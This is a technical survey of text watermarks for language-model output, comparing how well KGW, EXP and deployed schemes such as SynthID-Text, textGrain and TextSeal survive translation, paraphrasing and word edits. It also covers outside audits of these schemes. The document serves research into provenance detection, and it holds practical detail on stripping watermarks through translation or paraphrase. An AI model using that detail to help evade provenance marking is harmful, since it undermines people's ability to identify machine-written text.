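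EXP-edit doesn't use the preceding tokens, but its key holds a separate number for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The number for "Kaffee" is unrelated to the number for "coffee", so the alignment search has nothing to match.

Some tokens survive translation because the two languages share them, such as names, numbers and pieces of related words. Suppose "Maria Keller moved to Hamburg in 2019" becomes "Maria Keller zog 2019 nach Hamburg", and each word counts as one token. With a one-token window, only "Keller" still follows the same word as before. With a four-token window, no word keeps its full window. EXP-edit can still match "Maria", "Keller" and either "Hamburg" or "2019", but not both, because they have changed places.

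These leftovers rarely raise the z-score much. In the earlier worked example, an unedited text of 200 tokens had a z-score of 8.8 under KGW and 15.3 under EXP. If 10 of the translation's 200 tokens kept their keyed numbers, the scores would be about 0.4 and 0.8. The actual scores would usually be lower, because the second half of a name usually carries little signal.

If the user instead asks the watermarked chatbot to translate, the chatbot watermarks the German text as it writes, and the detector can find this new watermark.

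### Round trips through French and Russian

Kuditipudi and colleagues compared KGW with both of their fixed-sequence detectors, EXP and EXP-edit, on text translated into French or Russian and back by a machine translation model. OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B generated the text by continuing news articles. KGW used δ = 2 and a one-token window. The experiment did not include Aaronson's version of exponential sampling.

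One of the French examples is a political commentary on healthcare. The translator dropped a sentence and turned "soft on dependency" into "gentle on addiction", but a 15-word sentence containing "harder and more expensive than ever" came back word for word. If each word counts as one token, at least 14 of those words would keep their keyed numbers with a one-token window, and at least 11 with a four-token window. The detector's p-value for the first 50 tokens of the returned text was at most 0.0002, about the lowest the test allowed.

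Such intact stretches explain why French did limited damage. EXP, with its rigid alignment, did about as well as EXP-edit.

Russian did much more damage. Only EXP-edit reliably reached a p-value below 0.05, and longer texts did not help EXP or KGW. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that longer passages may be more ambiguous to translate. A simpler possible reason for EXP is that the first added or missing word throws off its rigid alignment. KGW's detector recovers after each change, so it is harder to explain why longer texts did not help it.

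Russian also has no articles, so a translator going back into English has to guess where "a" and "the" belong. Each wrong guess breaks up a run of original tokens, which may partly explain why the results for Russian and French differ.

The ranking was different for the instruction-following model Alpaca-7B, which answered 200 user requests. KGW did better than EXP-edit after both round trips, with a clear lead after Russian. KGW had also been ahead on Alpaca's unedited answers, while EXP-edit had started slightly ahead on the other two models. In these tests, the watermark with the stronger signal before translation generally kept the stronger signal afterwards.

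Kuditipudi and colleagues checked only a few translations for accuracy. A bad translation can remove more of the watermark than a good one, but few users would publish it, so the results may make the watermarks look more fragile than they are in practice. The researchers also say that a different translation model might remove the watermark far more effectively.

### Round trips through Spanish

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *PMARK*, which introduces a watermark based on the meaning of whole sentences. They tested KGW and the MarkLLM toolkit's two implementations of Aaronson's scheme, EXP and EXPGumbel, as baselines. OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B continued 500 web texts and 500 passages from the book collection BookSum, generating up to 256 tokens each time at a temperature of 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B then translated the generated text into Spanish and back. Huo and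 colleagues also paraphrased the generated text one sentence at a time with three models, and deleted or replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the words.

The table gives the percentage of texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model and text | Watermark | Unedited | Pegasus | Parrot | GPT-3.5 | Spanish round trip | 5 / 15 / 30% deleted | 5 / 15 / 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
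| OPT-1.3B, web | KGW | 100 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 51.4 | 90.5 | 100 / 100 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 98.5 |
| | EXP | 99.0 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 21.2 | 90.6 | 98.0 / 96.0 / 72.0 | 98.4 / 96.8 / 80.4 |
| | EXPGumbel | 98.6 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 55.6 | 94.2 | 97.2 / 97.2 / 95.0 | 97.8 / 96.8 / 94.0 |
| Mistral-7B, web | KGW | 100 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 54.2 | 87.8 | 100 / 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 99.8 / 99.0 |
| | EXP | 99.2 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 88.8 | 98.2 / 93.2 / 63.0 | 98.2 / 95.6 / 74.0 |
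| | EXPGumbel | 98.6 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 40.2 | 92.0 | 98.2 / 97.2 / 91.4 | 98.2 / 98.2 / 92.6 |
| Mistral-7B, BookSum | KGW | 100 | 84.2 | 90.2 | 35.8 | 93.0 | 100 / 99.8 / 99.0 | 100 / 100 / 99.6 |
| | EXP | 99.8 | 36.4 | 47.2 | 10.4 | 93.6 | 98.4 / 95.6 / 76.8 | 98.6 / 97.2 / 82.2 |
| | EXPGumbel | 99.6 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 95.6 | 98.6 / 98.2 / 95.2 | 98.6 / 98.2 / 95.0 |
| OPT-1.3B, BookSum | KGW | 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 / 0.6 | 1.4 / 1.2 / 1.4 |
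| | EXP | 98.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 / 2.2 / 1.6 | 6.0 / 2.4 / 3.2 |
| | EXPGumbel | 99.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 21.4 | 23.8 / 20.4 / 13.4 | 24.8 / 19.8 / 16.4 |

Outside the last block, all three watermarks survive translation well. KGW and EXP are never more than one percentage point apart, and EXPGumbel is two to four points ahead of both. All three have AUCs between 0.965 and 0.988. These results give no reason to prefer KGW or EXP over the other for text that has been through a literal round-trip translation.

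A detector can reach such rates even after losing most of the signal. In the worked example with four equally likely options, a 256-token text has a z-score of about 10 under KGW and 17 under EXP. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an average z-score of about 3.6 is enough to catch 90% of watermarked texts. The detector therefore needs a little over a third of the original signal for KGW and about a fifth for EXP.

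Paraphrasing did much more harm than translation. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, the detectors caught 36% to 54% of KGW texts and 10% to 21% of EXP texts. Unlike translation, which is meant to stay close to the source, paraphrasing is meant to move away from it. For Pegasus and Parrot, Huo and colleagues also chose the rewrites that shared the fewest word pairs with the original, and detection with a one-token window depends on those pairs.

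Google's SynthID detector caught 89% to 96% of texts after they were translated into Spanish and back, but at most 7.4% after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. Because SynthID normally uses a four-token window, these results suggest that the translation left long runs of words intact.

EXP and EXPGumbel apply the same sampling rule, so they should be equally robust if their windows have the same length. But when Huo and colleagues deleted 30% of the words, EXPGumbel's detection rate stayed above 90% while EXP's fell to between 63% and 77%. A shorter window for EXPGumbel would produce this pattern, though the paper does not give the window lengths.

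### The block where detection collapsed

In the last block, deleting 5% of the words lowered KGW's detection rate from 100% to 1.2%. The base models and settings do not explain this drop. OPT-1.3B's watermarks held up on web text, the BookSum watermarks held up with Mistral-7B, and the temperature and text length were the same throughout.

The deletions cannot explain it either. Removing 5% of the words should leave the signal in about 95% of the remaining tokens with a one-token window, and in about 81% with a four-token window. KGW's results also did not get worse with heavier editing, as its AUC was 0.583 after the 5% deletion and 0.629 after Huo and colleagues replaced 30% of the words.

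Low entropy does not explain these results, because it would have weakened the watermark before any editing, and the detectors caught nearly every unedited text. The edits also did not make the watermark undetectable for every scheme. In the same block, SynthID's detection rate was 99.2% after the 5% deletion and 96.0% after translation. Chance is not the cause either, since repeated measurements of the paraphrase results varied by less than two points for KGW and both versions of EXP.

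Huo and colleagues do not explain the collapse. The most likely reason is a fault in the test, such as running the detector on the edited texts with the wrong key, so this block of results is poor evidence that either watermark is fragile.

*AliMark* found no detectable trace of KGW after Pegasus paraphrased OPT-1.3B's web text. A similar fault may be the cause, since the two papers roughly agree on EXP.

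PMARK's own watermark has the model draft 64 versions of each sentence and choose one by its meaning. This helped little against translation. In the three sound blocks, its detection rate was 94% to 96%, at most two points above EXPGumbel's. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text, its rate was at least 92% and its lead was much larger. SemStamp, an earlier watermark based on sentence meaning, did worse than KGW after translation, with a rate of 70% to 87%. Using sentence meaning therefore seems to help mainly against rewrites that leave few phrases intact.

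### A French round trip with the opposite result

Guo, Smith and Uchendu reported in *Signature vs. Substance* (November 2025) that translation removes KGW almost completely. They used OPT-1.3B, web text and the MarkLLM toolkit, with one version of Llama 3 to paraphrase the texts and another to translate them into French and back.

| Watermark | AUC, unedited | AUC, paraphrased | AUC, French round trip |
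|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| EWD | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Unbiased | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| SIR | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

EWD is a variant of KGW whose detector gives more weight to high-entropy tokens. Unbiased changes token probabilities so that the changes average out over keys. SIR computes its boosts from the meaning of the preceding text. Guo and colleagues did not test EXP.

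For KGW, an AUC of 0.52 is barely better than guessing. Huo and colleagues measured 0.978 with the same model and the same web collection, but they translated through Spanish instead of French. The choice of French alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that translating text into French and back often preserves long phrases.

The translations probably differed between the two tests. SIR's AUC also fell to 0.67 in Guo's test, compared with 0.949 in Huo's, so the problem was not specific to KGW. Guo's translator may have moved further from the original wording or made more mistakes, but the paper does not report how accurate the translations were. Some of Guo's texts may also have been short, because the source passages ranged from 50 to 500 words. That could explain why KGW's AUC was only 0.95 before any changes.

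### Text that stays in the new language

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024) describes a one-way attack in which a user gets the chatbot's answer in one language and then translates it into the language they want. The user doesn't need a round trip because the watermarked answer was already in another language.

Schäfer and colleagues measured how well KGW survives translation. They had Llama-3.2-3B continue English web texts for 200 tokens, then used GPT-4o-mini to translate the results into German or French. KGW used γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a three-token window. The table gives averages over three runs, with detection thresholds set on human-written English texts. DEW (Dual-Embedding Watermarking) is their own scheme.

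| Watermark | Unedited, 1% FPR | German, 1% FPR | German, 5% FPR | French, 1% FPR | French, 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.9% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| SynthID | 99.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| SIR | 98.7% | 32.1% | 59.1% | 29.5% | 56.1% |
| X-SIR | 94.9% | 42.9% | 61.5% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| DEW | 99.3% | 55.5% | 88.2% | 33.7% | 72.5% |

KGW's detection rates are close to the false-positive rates, which is consistent with almost none of the watermark surviving translation. A shorter window doesn't help. In another version of the paper, KGW's detection rate in German at a 1% false-positive rate was 2.2% with a one-token window, 1.4% with three tokens and 1.8% with five.

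Schäfer and colleagues describe EXP but did not test it, so their experiments don't directly compare KGW and EXP on He and colleagues' problem. The closest substitute they tested is SynthID, in a mode that, like EXP, preserves each token's probability on average and takes its keyed numbers from the preceding tokens, and it did no better than chance. Since a German translation gives both the KGW and EXP detectors new keyed numbers, there is no reason to expect EXP to do better than KGW.

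### Giving a word and its translation the same mark

One remedy, X-SIR (He et al.), groups words by meaning across languages, so that "coffee" and "Kaffee" always get the same boost. It builds on SIR, which already gives words similar boosts when the preceding texts have similar meanings.

Both parts are necessary. If KGW only put "coffee" and "Kaffee" on the same side of every list, the detector would still compute a different list after translation, because the preceding tokens would be different. With a multilingual summary of the text's meaning, WaterPool might find the right key in its database, but the colours of the German words under that key would still be unrelated to those of the English words.

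Differences between languages also limit grouping. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and German has a different word for each, but a token can belong to only one group. German also joins "coffee cup" into "Kaffeetasse", which a tokenizer may split into pieces that match no dictionary entry.

DEW replaces fixed groups with a sliding scale of similarity. It represents each candidate token and the preceding few tokens as lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when meanings are close. Secret random matrices scramble both embeddings. The software then adds this boost to the candidate's logit:

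boost = λ × tanh(γ√n × similarity)

Here λ sets the strength of the watermark, n is the length of the scrambled embeddings, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. In this formula γ controls how quickly the boost levels off, not the size of a green list. A small change in meaning changes the boost only slightly, so a good translation of a word should keep part of its signal.

Schäfer and colleagues checked this by removing one kind of meaning at a time. The full scheme caught 43.8% of German translations at a nominal 1% false-positive rate, with thresholds set on unwatermarked English text from the same model. The detection rate fell to 4.3% when only the preceding text kept its meaning, and to 0.5% when only the candidate tokens did.

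The detection rates for DEW probably overstate how well it works on translated text, because the thresholds were set on English text. Schäfer and colleagues also compared translated watermarked texts with translated unwatermarked ones, and the AUC was only 0.71 in German and 0.72 in French. With an AUC of 0.71, the German detection rate can be 88.2% only if at least about 20% of unwatermarked translations are also flagged, although the threshold was meant to flag only 5% of unwatermarked texts. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, about two thirds of unwatermarked translations are flagged.

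Much of DEW's apparent success in German therefore seems to come from German text scoring higher in general. A provider would need a separate threshold for each language, and the detection rate would then be much lower. The results for SIR and X-SIR may have the same problem, since their thresholds also came from English.

DEW's results also depend on the model's token embeddings. At the nominal 1% FPR, it detected 3.9% of German translations on Gemma-7B and 5.6% on Falcon-7B. When Schäfer and colleagues substituted Llama's embeddings, the rates rose to 50.6% and 47.6%. Detection of French translations improved much less, by 0.8 percentage points on Gemma and 9.1 on Falcon.

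In principle, grouping could work with EXP too. The software could add up the probabilities of the words in each group, use keyed numbers to choose a group, and then draw a word from that group at random. The watermark would lose the signal from choices between close synonyms such as "big" and "large", and the keyed numbers would have to stay the same when the preceding words are translated. Schäfer and colleagues mention PASA, a 2026 scheme by Ai and He that also uses the total probabilities of groups, but they did not test it. PASA's detector needs a second language model.

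### Translating back before the test

A detector could also translate a suspect German text into English and then run the ordinary test. This works the same way for KGW and EXP and needs no change to either watermark. Because the text then makes a round trip, the round-trip results for Spanish, French and Russian give a rough idea of how well this might work. For KGW, those results range from almost no signal in Guo's test to AUCs between 0.965 and 0.988 in Huo's, excluding the block where detection collapsed.

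Detection would be harder than in those experiments because the person running the detector would not know which translator the user had chosen or whether the user had edited the German version, and might not know the original language. Testing ten languages would require a stricter threshold to keep the same overall false-positive rate, just as testing ten keys would.

The detector must also use a translation model that doesn't add the watermark being tested for. If the provider used its own watermarked chatbot to translate a person's German essay into English, the translation would contain the watermark, and the detector would flag human writing. With an unwatermarked translator, the false-positive rate should stay close to normal, because the translator chooses its words without the key. But the provider has to run a translation model on every suspect text.

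## Watermarks in use today and what they took from the two schemes

Plain EXP with a fixed key always gives the same answer to a prompt. Companies that wanted EXP because it leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged therefore had to add back some ordinary randomness. More randomness weakens the link between the key and the words, so each design makes the watermark somewhat harder to detect in exchange for more varied answers.

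Article 50 of the EU AI Act brought these designs into more products. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Google had already been marking Gemini's text since 2024.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates at random from the model's probabilities, and the same token may come up many times. In each round, the key, the context window and the token determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The software then pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, breaking ties at random. A tournament of m rounds starts with 2^m candidates and leaves one winner (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*).

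Each round works like a green list. The tokens with a 1 are green, which is about half the vocabulary, and the list changes with the round as well as the window. A token with probability p fills 2p of a match's two places on average. If P_G is the total probability of the green tokens, a green token wins against every red opponent and half of its green ones, while a red token wins only half its matches against red ones. One round therefore changes p to

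p × (2 − P_G) if the token is green

p × (1 − P_G) if the token is red

If "tea" starts with a 50% chance, "coffee" with 30% and "water" with 20%, and only "coffee" is green in the first round, the chances become 35% for "tea", 51% for "coffee" and 14% for "water". If "coffee" and "water" are green in the second round, the chances become 12% for "tea", 69% for "coffee" and 19% for "water".

Averaged over keys, KGW's boost shifts probability towards unlikely words, but here the gains and losses cancel, so "coffee" still has a 30% chance. As the number of rounds grows, the probability concentrates on a single token and the key alone decides the outcome, as in EXP. With fewer rounds, the choice of token is more random, so answers vary more and the signal is weaker.

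The detector averages the 0s and 1s of the text's tokens over all rounds, which gives 1/2 in ordinary text. In watermarked text, the first round's average is 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4, which is 0.655 in this example and 1/2 when the model has only one possible token. SynthID-Text also turns off the watermark when a context window recurs in a response, which prevents loops.

Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) places it in a family of schemes, dating back to Aaronson's proposal, that change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google's trial on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, which found no significant difference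 in users' ratings, but Google ran that trial itself and published only the overall result.

### textGrain's blocks and budget

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It groups tokens as a green list does, but into many blocks instead of two, and it scores them with keyed Gumbel numbers as EXP does. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee set out the steps:

1. The key and the context window divide the vocabulary into B blocks and fill a table of B rows and m columns with Gumbel numbers.
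2. The software spreads each block's probability over the m columns, favouring cells with high numbers. Every column must receive the same total, 1/m.
3. The key picks a column. The software draws a block at random according to the probabilities in that column, then draws a token from the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

Suppose there are two columns and two blocks, one containing "tea" and the other "coffee" and "water", and each block has a probability of 50%. If the key had no influence, every cell would hold 25%. If the Gumbel numbers favour "tea" in the first column and the other block in the second, the software might put 40% in each favoured cell and 10% in each of the others.

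| Next token | If the key picks column 1 | If the key picks column 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| coffee | 12% | 48% | 30% |
| water | 8% | 32% | 20% |

Averaged over the columns, the probabilities still match the model's, and no single column determines the outcome. The entropy budget limits how far the software may move from the even table. The choice among the three drinks has 1.49 bits of entropy, and knowing the column removes 0.28 of them, or about 19%. A larger budget would allow more lopsided columns, which would strengthen the signal but make answers less varied.

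The detector looks up the Gumbel number for each token's block in the chosen column, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and adds up the scores with Aaronson's formula. In theory, heavy editing of long texts can make textGrain undetectable when EXP would still be detectable.

### TextSeal's two keys

Meta's TextSeal keeps EXP's rule but switches at random between two keys, which weakens the signal because the detector has to average both scores.

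In *TextSeal2*, Sander and colleagues remove this loss by blending the keyed numbers with fresh ones. They take the method from AutoMark, a 2026 system by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev. The software converts each keyed number R to the matching point on a bell curve, mixes in random noise η from the same curve, and converts the result back:

R̃ = Φ(ρ × Φ⁻¹(R) + √(1 − ρ²) × η)

Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. R̃ is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so EXP's proof still holds and every token keeps its probability. The scheme is plain EXP when ρ is 1, and the key has no influence when ρ is 0.

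In the earlier example, "coffee" won with a keyed number of 0.9 against 0.6 for "tea". With ρ = 0.9 and no noise, "coffee" still wins. If the noise is −1 for "coffee" and +1.5 for "tea", their numbers become 0.76 and 0.81, and "tea" wins instead. At ρ = 0.9, the key accounts for roughly 64% of the entropy in typical choices, and the random noise accounts for the rest.

TextSeal2 still uses two keys, but it merges them into one set of numbers before adding the noise, so the detector can score every token at full strength. If Meta published one key, anyone could run a weaker test. With ρ = 0.9, that test caught 67% of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 91% using both keys.

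### Mistral's keyrings

Mistral switches keys less often. According to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, the company holds many sets of keys, called keyrings, secretly draws one for each request, and then samples by EXP's rule. A repeated prompt usually gets a different keyring and so a different answer. Mistral can also add noise, as TextSeal2 does.

Because the whole answer uses one keyring, every token adds to the same signal, but the detector does not receive the keyring's identity. If it tested 64 keyrings separately, the Bonferroni correction would raise the z-score threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 from about 3.1 to 4.2. The median text would then need about 80% more tokens, slightly less than the doubling that TextSeal's two keys cause when used equally.

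Mistral's detector, TextOrca, gives some tokens more weight than others and calculates a conservative p-value. It also works on TextSeal's output, and Mistral found that it detected more of those texts than TextSeal's own weighted test did.

Plain EXP is also still available. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes a version built into vLLM, open-source software for running language models.

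### Comparisons at equal variety

A watermark can always be made easier to detect by making answers more alike, so a fair comparison holds variety constant. In *TextSeal2*, Sander and colleagues measured variety by how much the answers to the same question overlap in wording, then compared detection at the same overlap. They used Qwen3.5-9B at a temperature of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The table shows how many 200-token answers each method detected.

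| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, only TextSeal is clearly behind, since the other gaps are within the margin of error. The order of TextSeal2 and textGrain also depends on the model. On 100-token answers, TextSeal2 led by 11 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, the two were level on Qwen3.5-9B, and textGrain led by 5 on Qwen3.5-27B.

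A better detector mattered more than the choice of watermark. Giving more weight to high-entropy tokens raised the detection rates on Qwen3.5-9B to 98% for SynthID-Text, 97% for textGrain and TextSeal2, and 93% for TextSeal, at almost the same variety.

The larger differences come from speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. When the large model rejects a token, it draws a replacement from adjusted probabilities. Reusing the same keyed numbers for that draw would bias it, because they were already used to select the rejected token. Earlier schemes switch to another key for the replacement, which splits the watermark signal between the keys.

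TextSeal2 continues the race instead. When the drafted token finishes, every other token still has some distance left to run, and those remaining distances again follow an exponential distribution. The software can therefore run one more race over them to choose a replacement without bias, and the replacement still carries the original keys' signal. OpenAI's own method for textGrain reached 84% in the same test but produced 5% fewer tokens per round of checking.

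Meta ran all these tests, using its own reconstruction of textGrain because OpenAI's code was not public. Mistral's tests instead favored Keyrings. On 256-token outputs, at the same false-positive rate and matched variety, Mistral detected 91% to 95% of Keyrings texts, a higher share than for texts marked with SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal2. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures. Each company found that its own watermark did at least as well as its rivals', and no outside group has compared them all.

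### How much editing they survive

Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

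This drop roughly matches the earlier survival formula for a short context window. If the 17% refers to the 200-token passages and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 43% of the signal survived. The formula gives 42% for a two-token window with 25% of the tokens replaced.

Sander and colleagues made a similar measurement on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, using three-token windows for their own watermarks and a stricter false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They paraphrased the answers with a small Llama model.

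| Watermark | Unedited | 10% of tokens replaced | 20% replaced | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| textGrain | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |

TextSeal started with the weakest signal and lost the most. None of the three remained useful after a paraphrase.

Anthropic has published no detection rates for Claude's watermark. It expects some of the watermark to survive light editing but a complete rewrite to remove it. United Nations University quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that the watermark may not survive paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing. Aaronson considers easy removal the main technical drawback of both Anthropic's scheme and his own.

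### Checks from outside

Few people can test these claims on the products. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic promised a detection service in August, but Stellman (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still could not test for Claude's watermark.

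Nemecek and colleagues sorted the disputed claims by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can check whether Claude's text contains hidden characters, and inspection so far supports Anthropic's statement that it does not. Testing whether the watermark affects Claude's quality would require paired outputs with and without it, which Anthropic has not released. It is harder still to check whether the watermark can identify a user. The published method stores no information about users, but a company could give each customer a different key, and only an audit of the keys could rule this out.

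The researchers then tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the mode that preserves each token's probability. On 500 open-ended questions, the watermark changed the text no more than a new random seed did. On programming problems, the share of correct answers fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on Llama and did not measurably change on Gemma.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector identified 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.57, partly because most programs were short.

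Meta's tests found a far stronger SynthID-Text signal than the audit did, even at a stricter false-positive rate. The two used different models, and may also have used different temperatures and numbers of tournament rounds. Neither result shows how well Google's or Anthropic's own detector works. The audit's evidence on quality is more useful because it agrees with the theory and comes from researchers outside the companies, but it is also about the method, not Claude or Gemini.

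Desyatirikov asked whether someone without the key could tell that Claude has a watermark. A published test asks the model to copy a sentence that ends in several digits and then add one of four words. If the watermark's keyed values depend on the digits, changing the digits should shift the choice of word in the same direction across many sentences.

The test found no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on a small Qwen model revealed one possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves repeated windows unmarked. If the software also counts windows in the prompt, a copied run of digits switches the watermark off where the test looks for it. A negative result therefore does not show that a model is unmarked.

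Desyatirikov next had the models write out a 40-digit number without spaces. The prompt showed the number with spaces, so the unbroken run of digits had not already appeared there. Changing the last digit shifted the share of Fable's most common word by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, neither of which Anthropic then listed as watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, which made the result inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. An unwatermarked Qwen model also showed a shift of 59 points.

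The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the other two models as marked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points, with no refusals and a pattern across the digits much like Fable's. A preference for certain digits would not explain why the pattern appeared in a model that had lacked it two months earlier. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift, and it is unclear why. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift, but that only Anthropic's detector could confirm it. The audit did not measure how well the mark survives editing.

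### Why the companies chose sampling

All these watermarks keep the model's probabilities unchanged on average, at least in the modes their makers recommend or describe. SynthID-Text also has a mode that shifts the probabilities for a stronger signal, but Google's live trial did not use it. Like KGW, SynthID-Text and textGrain use a key to sort the vocabulary, SynthID-Text in its rounds and textGrain in its blocks, but neither uses KGW's constant boost to the green list.

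That choice prioritizes quality. *TextSeal2* lists four requirements for a watermark in a product, none of which is resistance to editing. The watermark should preserve the model's probabilities, keep answers varied, add little delay and leave speculative decoding as fast as before. In the first TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues acknowledged that watermarks based on meaning are more robust, but left them out of their comparisons because they need an extra model and are harder to deploy. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

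Sampling with a key does not make a watermark harder to remove. These systems compute their keyed numbers from the preceding tokens, so editing damages their watermarks in the same way as it damages those of KGW and Aaronson's version of EXP. The randomness that restores variety also makes their signal weaker than plain EXP's, even before any editing.
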